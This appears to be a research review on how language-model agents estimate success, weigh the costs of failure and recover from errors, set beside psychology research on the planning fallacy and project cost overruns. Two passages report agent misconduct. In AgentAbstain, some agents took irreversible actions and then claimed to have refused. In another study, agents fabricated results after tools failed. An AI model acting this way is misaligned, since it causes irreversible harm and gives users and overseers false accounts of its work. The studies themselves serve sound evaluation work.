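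In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked five models how much more budget they would need to finish a task. The models could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges were more often too low than too high. In runs that went on to fail, the models still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run.

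Part of that optimism may come from the question, which assumes success. It covers only the tokens needed to finish, leaving no way to estimate how many a failed run will waste. The warnings were still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model reported that finishing was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

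Developers can also forecast token use without asking the model. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a program that predicts a run's remaining token use from what has happened so far.

### Side effects and the cost of failure

Some failures do much more harm than wasting tokens. An agent that cancels a flight before checking that it can book another may leave the traveller without a flight. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests for this kind of mistake with pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version but not in the other. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

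One remedy is to have a program predict the consequences of each action and warn the agent before it acts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that the effects on safety are inconsistent, and that unreliable predictions do not fully explain this. An agent may still act badly after a correct warning.

Another remedy is to concentrate checks on the actions with the greatest expected harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, note that a search and a bank transfer may both have a 20% chance of error, but only the search is easy to repeat. They multiply the chance that an action is wrong by the harm it would then do, and use the result to choose between letting the agent act, checking its work and asking a person. They estimate the harm from information about the tool, such as whether it can move money, and not from the model. In a simulation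 that gave both methods the same amount of computing, harmful side effects occurred in 14.8% of runs when the checks went to the actions most likely to be wrong, and in 7.0% with their method. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each type of check works, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tells the model the loss from each wrong choice and asks it for the probability of the event. In its example, the event has a 30% chance of happening. Acting leads to a loss of 20 if the event does not happen, and holding back leads to a loss of 80 if it does. The expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so the model should act.

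None of these experiments required a model to estimate both the chance that its own plan would fail and how bad the failure would be. Researchers asked for the probability and either supplied the loss, took it from other information or left it out. This is a serious gap, because an agent could be perfectly calibrated about p and still choose Plan A if it didn't consider the loss of 500.

### Telling the explanations apart

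An agent that imagined only successful runs would be overconfident, but overconfidence does not prove that an agent does this. An overconfident agent might consider the right failures but overrate its ability to avoid them, or it might give high numbers out of habit, as Gemini's average of 99% suggests. In the browser example, the agent named a specific risk before anyone asked it to look for flaws, so models at least sometimes think of failure unprompted.

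A model's internal activity might also contain better information about its chances of success than its output does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from the internal activity of three small models more accurately than from measures based on the models' text. But a separate program made those predictions, so they do not show that the models could have used the same information themselves.

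Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment in two parts. First, they would run an agent many times on each task to measure its true success rate. Before further attempts, they would ask for an estimate in one of four ways: with no preparation, after the agent describes a run that succeeds, after it describes a run that fails and explains why, or after a bare instruction to be cautious. The third version resembles a premortem, an exercise in which people imagine that their project has failed. Each explanation predicts a different change from the unprepared estimate:

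| Cause of overconfidence | After describing a success | After describing a failure | After a request for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining only successful runs | Little change | Falls, mostly on tasks the agent often fails | Little change |
| Overrating its own skill | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| A habit of giving high numbers | Little change | Falls about equally on all tasks | Falls about equally on all tasks |

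Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt combined a search for failures with a sceptical tone, so its results can't be used to tell the first row from the third. GPT's even drop looks more like the third row, while the uneven drops for Gemini and Claude look more like the first.

The second part would test the agent's choices. Researchers would offer contracts that pay $1 for success and charge L dollars for failure, and vary L. A risk-neutral agent should accept only if

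p > L / (1 + L)

which is 50% when L is 1, 90% when L is 9 and 99% when L is 99. In half the offers, they would also tell the agent its measured success rate. An agent that only misjudges p would then choose well, while an agent that ignores the cost of failure would keep the same threshold whatever the penalty.

Some offers should build the penalty into the environment without stating it. For example, the task could involve a script that would erase the only copy of a database if it were faulty. The researchers would ask the agent what harm a failure would do, then see whether it makes a backup first.

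## Experiments on language-model agents trained on successes or faced with failing steps

Developers often train language-model agents only on successful runs, and agents usually do much worse after a step goes wrong. Researchers have not yet shown that this training causes the poor recovery. They have found that failed runs can be useful for training, and that reminding an agent of past failures can help or hurt depending on when it sees the reminder.

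### What a success filter removes

Standard methods of training agents discard the 60% to 75% of collected runs that fail, according to *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026). This removes some examples of an agent noticing an error, backing out and choosing another route, but successful runs contain many more. In Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover*, a language model classified about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71. Agents recovered from 95% of the errors in successful runs.

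A training set of successes therefore contains many recoveries but few failed recovery attempts. As the theory of success conditioning predicts, an agent that copies these runs will still favor the methods that work more often. But the data no longer show how often each method fails. They also omit runs in which the agent rightly gave up, unless the developers counted those as successes.

Filtering for success also changes the mix of tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were longer and more varied than successful ones. For one agent, OpenHands, they were 31% longer on one set of tasks and 82.5% longer on another. Hard tasks probably explain this, since they take longer and fail more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs in which controlling for difficulty reversed the link between length and failure. Filtering by result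 alone also keeps runs that reached the answer by brittle trial and error. The same paper cites evidence that many successful runs are "Lucky Passes" of this kind.

### Training on failures as well

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared training on correct and incorrect answers, but in question-answering models rather than agents. They had one model write solutions to maths problems, then trained others on either the correct or the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 53.5% on maths tests either way. On general reasoning tests, it scored 51.4% after training on correct solutions and 66.2% after training on incorrect ones. When the training questions covered general knowledge instead, training on correct answers gave better results on general reasoning but worse results on maths.

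Tian and colleagues think the incorrect solutions helped because they were more varied and often contained sound steps, so the model was less likely to memorise a few templates. Incorrect solutions also tend to come from harder problems, which could account for part of the gain. Either way, the model was imitating the incorrect solutions, so this experiment does not show that it learned what to avoid.

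*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) made a similar comparison for agents that work by typing commands. The table shows how often two student models succeeded after training on other models' runs.

| Training runs | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 successes by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| 8,100 successes by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
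| 2,500 failures by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |

The larger student learned more from DeepSeek's successes than from its failures, and slightly more from those failures than from Claude's successes. But DeepSeek's successes outnumbered its failures by more than three to one, so the table does not isolate the effect of success.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested whether training a model on mistakes leads it to make more of them. The test used artificial maths problems, with wrong steps inserted into correct solutions and each followed by a marker that meant "go back". Even when half the steps contained an error, there was generally no need to stop the model from learning to predict the wrong steps.

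### Relabelling failures as successes

AgentHER applies hindsight relabelling, a technique from reinforcement learning, to language-model agents. For example, an agent asked for a supplier below a certain price might compare seven and find that the cheapest is just above the limit. The run failed, but it would be a good answer to a request for the cheapest of the seven. AgentHER has one language model write a new request that the run satisfies and a second model check it. Human judges rated 97% of a sample of the accepted requests as valid.

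Ding collected 500 successful and 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and tested the trained models on other WebArena tasks. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with randomly assigned requests | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points across four models and two benchmarks. Pairing runs with random requests produced 2.6 points of an 8.7-point gain, so some of the benefit came from having more runs to imitate, whether or not they matched the request.

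Relabelling adds successes but restores very little information about risk. Suppose an agent finds a cheap enough supplier in 30 runs out of 100. A success filter keeps only those 30 runs. Relabelling could keep all 100, but the 70 failures would be labelled as successes at other requests. Neither dataset shows that the original request fails 70% of the time.

One part of AgentHER keeps some information about the failure by training the model to prefer the run paired with its new request over the same run paired with the original one. Leaving this part out lowered the success rate from 26.5% to 24.0%. The model can learn from this training that a particular run did not satisfy the original request, but not how often such runs fail or how much harm they do.

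AgentHER also discards runs with major errors, including "catastrophic tool misuse". This makes sense for collecting good demonstrations, but these runs contain the most information about tail risk. Ding measured only task success, so the effect on an agent's caution is unknown.

### Starting from a broken state

Tests that begin after a step has failed measure how well an agent recovers, but not whether it allowed for the failure beforehand. A traveller who misses a connection and quickly finds another flight has recovered well, but may still have been wrong to book such a tight connection.

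*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent-building company Letta, describes a test in which a weak model attempted command-line tasks and five stronger models then had to finish the ones it failed, starting from the state it had left behind. The stronger models averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% when they started afresh. Some of that drop could reflect harder tasks, because Letta kept only those the weak model had failed.

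Scores from a fresh start were a poor guide to recovery in this test. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score, 34.8%, but came third at recovery, while GPT-5 scored only 20.2% and came first.

Models did worse when they received a summary of the failed attempt than when they saw only the files it had left, and worst when they received its full history. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a possible reason in six very small models. Seeing a tool call fail raised the probability that the models would make the same call again from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of this effect, so the models seem to have been copying that text.

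*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) reports 864 restarts of three GPT-5.6 models from 12 of Recovery-Bench's broken states. Each restart used one of three strategies: retrying, checking the work so far, or handing over to a replacement agent. The researchers tried each strategy once, picked the best and tested it in further trials, where it succeeded 1.4%, 4.5% and 8.3% of the time for the three models. However, 487 of the restarts ended because the model did not follow the test's protocol, so these rates partly measure how well the models followed the required format.

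Xu and colleagues mainly warn against judging recovery by whether repeated trials agree on the best strategy. For the weakest model, pairs of trials agreed 85.4% of the time, but only because every strategy had failed in both. They prove that a record of which of two strategies won each comparison can't show whether their success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so a developer could correctly identify the better strategy without knowing that it fails 80% of the time.

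### Tools that fail

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, gave agents more than 4,000 functions for answering questions from databases. They disabled the first relevant function an agent tried, told the agent, and left another combination that would work. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. When Qwen2.5-72B had only the three functions relevant to the question, it did only slightly worse after a failure, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the alternative. When no solution existed, Qwen usually kept trying until it ran out of turns, while Llama 3.3 stopped more readily.

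Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine newer models, none of which is among today's best. The tools in their 400 tasks returned either an error message or wrong data in a normal format, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults disappeared on a second try and others were permanent. The researchers also tried a prompt that warned of failures and outlined ways to recover. The table gives success rates for two models.

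| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | | 71.3% | |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong data, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong data, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Claude had the best score of all nine models when nothing failed, but without the warning it averaged 22% across the four kinds of fault, behind Gemini at 26% and GPT-5.5 at 31%. Among the six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on ordinary tasks but only 5 points in recovery rate. Ordinary scores better predicted performance under failure in *Hell or High Water*, where the models that ranked first and last without failures also ranked first and last with them.

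*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes made up results even when they could see that a tool had failed. Asking an agent to reflect on its errors helps little when a tool fails silently, because the agent sees no error. The paper proposes a separate monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools actually returned.

### Whether filtered training is to blame

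None of these tests varied the agents' training, so they cannot show that filtered data caused the poor recovery. The agents may instead have been distracted by their histories or had difficulty finding an alternative. The training experiments did vary the data, but they measured overall success, not recovery. They show that an agent's performance depends on which runs developers keep in the training data. It is still a conjecture that deleting failures makes agents recover badly or plan with too little caution.

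*PALADIN* (2025) comes closer to connecting the two. Its developers trained agents on about 50,000 runs, 80% of them rich in recoveries, and tested the agents with deliberately injected errors. To isolate the effect of filtering out failures, researchers could train two copies of one model on equal numbers of runs from the same tasks, then break the same tools for both. They would train one copy only on successes and the other on a mix of successes and failures marked as failures.

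### Lessons at the moment of failure

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that telling an agent everything that might go wrong can backfire, although it would be much simpler than retraining the agent. Sentry is a program that monitors an agent's most recent steps for problems such as endless loops or claims without evidence. When it detects one, it shows the agent up to five lessons from similar failures. It saves a new lesson only after judging that the agent has recovered.

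Ji and colleagues tested a fixed list of lessons with Qwen3.5-9B on simulated shopping (WebShop) and on recorded web tasks (Mind2Web Replay). Sentry detected failures and prompted repairs in all three versions:

| Lessons the agent saw | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Matching lessons after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, plus the full list throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |

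Keeping the full list in view removed 60% of the benefit on WebShop and 44% on Mind2Web Replay, although the agent still did better than with no lessons. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues deleted the lessons about failure from the notes that another system, ACE, keeps permanently in view, and the WebShop reward rose from 0.335 to 0.391. One agent with such notes found a product that matched the request, but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

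They also split 200 runs at the point where Sentry would have intervened, and continued each run both with and without its help. The final score was higher with help in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026) turned lessons into short programs that run only in situations where the agent is likely to fail. Qwen2.5-7B answered 51.0% of web-search questions correctly with these programs and 20.5% with written lessons in its prompt. The programs' timing may not explain the whole difference, because they can also change the agent's next action. The difference was much smaller on maths problems, where the model scored 35.9% with the programs and 32.8% with written lessons.

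These results are consistent with the benefit of the warning in Zhu and colleagues' test. Their warning was general, and they used it only when they had broken a tool. It raised Claude's average success rate across the four faults by 20 points. If it also lowered the success rate by 5 points whenever nothing was broken, it would be worth including only if tools failed in more than 20% of tasks. A long list of specific dangers probably does more harm, and most of its items will not apply to a given task.

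Showing the lesson only after a failure doesn't help if the damage is permanent. An agent about to choose Plan A needs to know about the possible loss of 500 before it acts. For such choices, the lesson should appear when the agent proposes the risky action. Liu and colleagues' programs can do this because they inspect each proposed action before it takes effect.

### Checks and fallbacks in written plans

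A plan that anticipates failure would include checks, fallbacks and conditions for stopping. *Planning for Contingencies*, a paper on classical AI planning, sets out assumptions under which a planner can safely omit such steps. They include that the planner knows everything about the starting conditions, such as whether a road is blocked, and that every action has a predictable result. Agents that use real websites and tools can rarely make either assumption.

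Researchers do not appear to have measured directly how often language models' plans include these steps. The closest evidence is in *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which asked models to plan routes through a simulated grid. Failed answers used words such as "check" and "block" more often than successful ones. The models seemed to test possible routes without tracking which ones they had already ruled out. Word counts are a crude measure, and this explanation rests mainly on a close reading of one answer.

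Counting checks would therefore be a poor way to measure anticipation. A better measure would be whether the plan deals with a known weak point in the task. In the earlier example of the agent that cancels a flight too soon, a good plan would keep the old booking until the agent had confirmed a new one.

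## Psychological experiments on how people forecast their own plans

People also leave setbacks out of their plans. Scientists and writers often underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have missed many of their own schedules. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this the *planning fallacy* in *Intuitive Prediction*. Someone who commits it may know that similar projects usually finish late and still expect this one to finish on time. Later experiments have repeatedly confirmed this optimism. The usual remedies can make forecasts less optimistic, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy.

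### Inside and outside views

People can forecast from the details of a plan, such as its steps and their possible difficulties (the *inside view*), or from how long similar projects took (the *outside view*).

Kahneman and Tversky blame the planning fallacy on the inside view. A building will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, spells of bad weather and so on. If there are ten such disturbances, each with an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is

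1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Planners who add a margin for delay usually add too little, because they start from the original estimate and stay close to it. Past completion times already include delays, even ones nobody would have thought to list.

The outside view ignores whatever is special about the present case, so Kahneman and Tversky recommend combining the two. The planner starts from the average for similar cases, then moves toward their own estimate according to how well such estimates have predicted results:

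forecast = average + r × (own estimate − average)

Suppose similar projects take 60 days on average and the planner expects this one to take 30. If the correlation between such estimates and actual times is 0.5, the forecast is 45 days. If the correlation is 0, the estimates have no predictive value and the forecast stays at 60. Planners of large projects use a related method called reference-class forecasting.

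Kahneman learned about the outside view from his own mistake. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course about decision making. Each member wrote down how many months the team would need to finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He asked the team's expert on curriculum development how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team ignored this and finished about eight years later. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) tells this story, and *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the passage.

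In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the expert's figures "surely a fluke", and a single case cannot prove much. But the 40% failure rate is important because the team members had estimated only how long it would take to finish, and a number of months cannot express the chance of never finishing. The expert's figure of seven to ten years also covered only the teams that succeeded.

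### Forecasts of when a thesis will be finished

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. Each student gave a best estimate, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible.

| | Average days from the survey | Students who finished by then |
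|---|---|---|
| If everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The students' best guesses were much closer to their best-case dates than to their worst-case dates, and about half the students missed even their worst-case dates. The averages exclude four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they understate the delays.

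The forecasts still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so a supervisor could have used them to predict which students would finish first. The worst-case dates were less biased than the best estimates, but no more accurate. They were off by an average of 23.2 days, early or late, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates.

In a second study, students forecast when they would finish everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days, but they took 10.7. On average, the students were 74% sure of meeting their forecasts for these tasks, but they met only 37% of them. Buehler and colleagues told some students that their forecasts would be checked. This made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to make a good impression.

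### What people think about as they forecast

In a third study, 78 students said their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Buehler and colleagues could use 67 of the recordings. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would proceed, 3% were about what might go wrong, 6% were about past successes, and 1% were about past problems. The students were 84% sure of finishing by the date they predicted, and 44% of them did.

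This fits the inside-view explanation well, but the recordings don't capture everything that influenced the forecasts. Only 15% of the recorded thoughts were about deadlines, yet the forecasts correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.87). Students who mentioned the past were not clearly more accurate, but so few did that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

A fourth study tested whether thinking about the past would improve people's forecasts. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only forecast when they would finish. A second group first recalled how long before their deadlines they usually finished. A third group also recalled this, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern, and described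 how that could plausibly happen.

| | No prompt | Recalled the past | Linked the past to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual time, days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the forecast date | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error, days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past had little effect on its own, even though the students remembered usually finishing only about a day before a deadline. Linking the past to the current task removed the bias on average, but only because some students became too pessimistic and balanced out those who were still too optimistic. The individual errors were as large as before. The students who made this link also had to imagine a slower course of events, so the study does not show whether remembering the past or imagining delay made the difference.

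Buehler and colleagues suggest that people discount their past delays by blaming them on unusual causes. Students who finished the computer assignment late gave reasons that they rated as more temporary, and more specific to that kind of assignment, than the reasons given by students who finished on time. Someone who was late last time because relatives visited may see no reason to expect a delay this time. But something else may delay them, and a forecast based on their past delays would allow for that.

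### Writing a pessimistic scenario and ignoring it

If people are optimistic because they never imagine setbacks, making them imagine some should lower their optimism. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 78 students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete an assignment. They first predicted when they would finish if events followed that account, then when they would really finish.

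| Account | Finish if it came true | Real forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days before the deadline | 1.5 days before |
| Realistic | 1.4 days before | 1.1 days before |
| Worst case | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before |

The worst-case accounts included about six problems each, while the realistic ones included about one problem per two accounts. Yet the groups' real forecasts did not differ significantly. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

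The students may have ignored the worst case because they found it far-fetched. They gave it an average plausibility of 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for the realistic account. In the second experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore let students choose their own three scenarios, asking only that each be different. The first scenario was usually the most optimistic, and it was the only one that helped predict the students' real forecasts. The third was more accurate than those forecasts on average. It put the finish 0.94 days before the deadline, while the real forecasts put it 1.79 days before, and the students actually finished 0.98 days before.

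In the third experiment, some students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case scenario, and others wrote none. Again, the forecasts did not differ significantly. Students who wrote the worst case first expected to finish 1.2 days before the deadline, and those who wrote no scenario expected to finish 2.0 days before it. That difference is in the expected direction, but individual forecasts varied so much that it could easily be due to chance. The experiments are therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

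In the fourth experiment, students wrote about filing their tax returns. Some had to describe a scenario they considered likely, in which everything went badly and they filed on the day of the deadline. They still expected to file 14 days before the deadline. In the fifth, other students read these accounts and predicted, on average, that the writers would file only 3.5 days before it.

Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people want to finish early and believe they can overcome whatever gets in the way. If so, people can think of failures but overrate their ability to deal with them. However, it may have been sensible for the writers to ignore their pessimistic stories, because the researchers had dictated what kind of story to write and the writers knew more about their own circumstances than the readers did. Among the people whose filing dates are known, those who had written pessimistic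 accounts filed about 13 days early, while their readers had expected them to file six days early. The second and third experiments are better evidence of a mistake, because the pessimistic scenarios there were closer to the truth than the optimistic ones.

None of the students had to say how likely each scenario was. Someone who gives a 40% chance to finishing on the day of the deadline and a 60% chance to finishing three days early should expect to finish 1.8 days early on average. A planner who lists what could go wrong but doesn't weight each scenario by its probability can easily go back to the original forecast.

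### Dividing a task into parts

Planners can also try listing everything a task involves, which psychologists call *unpacking*. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes a 2004 test by Kruger and Evans, who asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans reasoned that people otherwise overlook parts of the task.

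Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect depends on which parts of a task people think about. They asked students how long it would take to format a document. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes when the question mentioned no parts, 12.7 when it mentioned inserting special phonetic characters, and 6.2 when it mentioned adding bold and italics.

Estimates also depended on whether the question mentioned an early or a late step. Students imagined coming home from a jog and getting ready for a date. They allowed about 74 minutes when the question mentioned taking off their running clothes and about 49 when it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that mentioning an early step leads people to imagine the rest of the task in more detail. Mentioning obvious parts, such as taking a shower, had no significant effect.

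Nobody in these experiments did the tasks, so the results cannot show which estimates were most accurate. The wider evidence on unpacking is weak. Huang (2021) found no benefit from unpacking a to-do list in an online survey. Carney (2023) found that unpacking raised estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance. The paper *Backward planning* calls the results of earlier tests "somewhat mixed".

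Planning in detail can even increase optimism. According to *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on this research, Buehler and colleagues asked some people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. These people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A detailed schedule usually describes everything going smoothly, whereas a list of people to buy for reminds shoppers how much they have to do.

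### Chains of events

People also misjudge how quickly small risks add up. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet won if a single marble from a bag that was half red came out red. Another won only if seven draws in a row came out red from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble going back before the next draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was slightly lower:

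0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. That bet wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both choices to *anchoring*. People start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and do not adjust it enough for the number of draws.

A plan with many necessary steps resembles the bet on seven red marbles, and a machine that fails if any part fails resembles the bet on at least one. The same habit would make people overrate the plan's chances and underrate the machine's risk of failure. The experiment shows only the direction of the error, because each choice lowered people's chance of winning by just two percentage points. People also knew the chance of success at each draw, which real planners have to estimate.

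### The premortem

In a *premortem*, people about to start a project imagine that it has already failed, write down why, and use those reasons to improve the plan. *Planning 101*, a guide to planning techniques, recommends a similar exercise called Murphyjitsu for finding likely failures and fixing them in advance.

A 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they explained it as something that had certainly happened. The certainty seemed to matter more than whether the event was in the past or the future. The paper measured the number and type of reasons, not whether they were correct. But the psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, cited it in 2007 for the claim that the exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Advocates of the premortem often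 make the same claim.

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for responding to a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other exercises did, including a general critique and a list of pros and cons. This is useful if people were too confident. But the plan was hypothetical, so the researchers could not check whether the lower confidence was more accurate. The same question applies to bug-finding prompts for language models, which could lower confidence without making it more accurate.

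The experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a premortem would help. Students who wrote down how their work could go wrong still made much the same forecasts and finished no sooner. A premortem might still work better, because people imagine that the plan has already failed and are asked to change it. It might also help to have someone else read the list of reasons, because readers in the tax experiments took pessimistic accounts more seriously than the writers did. But those readers overreacted, so their forecasts would need checking too.

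A proper trial would assign real projects at random to a premortem or to an equally long ordinary planning meeting. Researchers could then compare how accurate the forecasts were and how often the projects succeeded. A premortem could help more projects succeed even if it didn't improve the forecasts, since a team can fix a weakness without knowing how likely it was to cause trouble.

### When optimism does little harm

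People do not underestimate the length of every task, and some researchers suspect that they mainly underestimate tasks longer than four or five minutes. Predicting when a task will be finished also differs from predicting how long the work will take. Buehler and colleagues' computer assignment took only about an hour, so the students' errors of a day or more must have come mostly from misjudging when they would get around to it. Dividing the assignment into parts would not reduce those errors much.

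Hadjichristidis and colleagues summarise a different explanation for why people underestimate how long tasks take, by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie, who argue that people do consult their memories but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. An outside view based on memory would then repeat the error, and a written record of past times would be a better guide.

Outsiders can overestimate how long other people will take. In Buehler and colleagues' fifth study, observers forecast when students from the unprompted group would finish the computer assignment. The observers expected it to take 8.5 days on average, the students had expected 5.5, and the actual time was 6.8. The observers were much more likely than the students to mention possible problems, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

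*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure can outweigh the average harm from planning badly. The model predicts that paying people for accurate forecasts will reduce the bias and paying them to finish quickly will increase it, and existing experiments are generally consistent with this. But Kahneman and Tversky note that the planning fallacy often persists even when people are penalised for underestimating, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation.

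An optimistic forecast might make people work harder, so correcting it could slow the work. Buehler and colleagues' fourth study provides some evidence against this. Students prompted to relate their past experience to their assignment predicted they would finish about a day and a half later than unprompted students did, but they did not actually finish significantly later. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and a longer project might give different results.

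Buehler and colleagues point out that missing a date you set yourself matters little if you still meet the real deadline. However, a student who hands in a thesis months late may lose a job. That student could keep the early date as a target but use a more realistic one to decide when to start the job.

### An exercise with puzzle plans

In 2024, the organiser of a planning workshop described an informal exercise with three junior AI alignment researchers. Each had to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* without trying any moves first. All three decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true, and then put the chance that it was true at about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another assumption and gave it about the same chance. All nine predictions they made this way were wrong.

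If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been less than 1 in 30,000. But each person made several of the predictions, probably with the same mistaken ideas about the level. There was also no comparison group, and the organiser chose puzzles that are meant to be counterintuitive. In a later, more experienced group, one person solved the level on the first try and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate.

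The researchers' reasoning was partly sound. The game's designer made sure that every level has a solution, so if a level really is impossible without some assumption, that assumption must be true. But the researchers wrongly thought they had ruled out every other solution. Real projects may have no solution, so a planner who reasons this way could be wrong about both the assumption and whether the project can succeed.

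## Records of how projects turned out against their forecasts

Public projects usually cost more than their planners forecast, and many deliver less. Planners can use records of past projects to correct the average error, but this gives them little protection against the few projects that go far over budget. The records also don't establish why cost forecasts are too low. They can make planners too pessimistic, because the records cover only the projects that people chose to build.

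### Costs and benefits of public projects

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. It compares each project's final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate when the decision to build was made. For benefits, it usually compares the first year's results, such as passenger numbers, with the forecast. In the table, 1.40 means 40% above the forecast.

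| Type | Actual cost / forecast | Actual benefit / forecast | First figure divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| Rapid bus lines | 1.41 | 0.42 | 3.36 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 2.12 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 1.68 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 1.45 |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.38 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 1.29 |

The last column shows the factor by which forecasts overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs. These factors are approximate because only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits. Flyvbjerg and Bester say that planners typically overestimate the ratio by 50% to 200%, but their averages imply only about 29% for roads, which supply more than half the cost data. The figures for rapid bus lines come from six projects at most.

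A few very expensive projects can pull an average well above the typical result. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes samples in which the median overrun was 15% for roads and 40% for rail.

### The heavy tail in information technology

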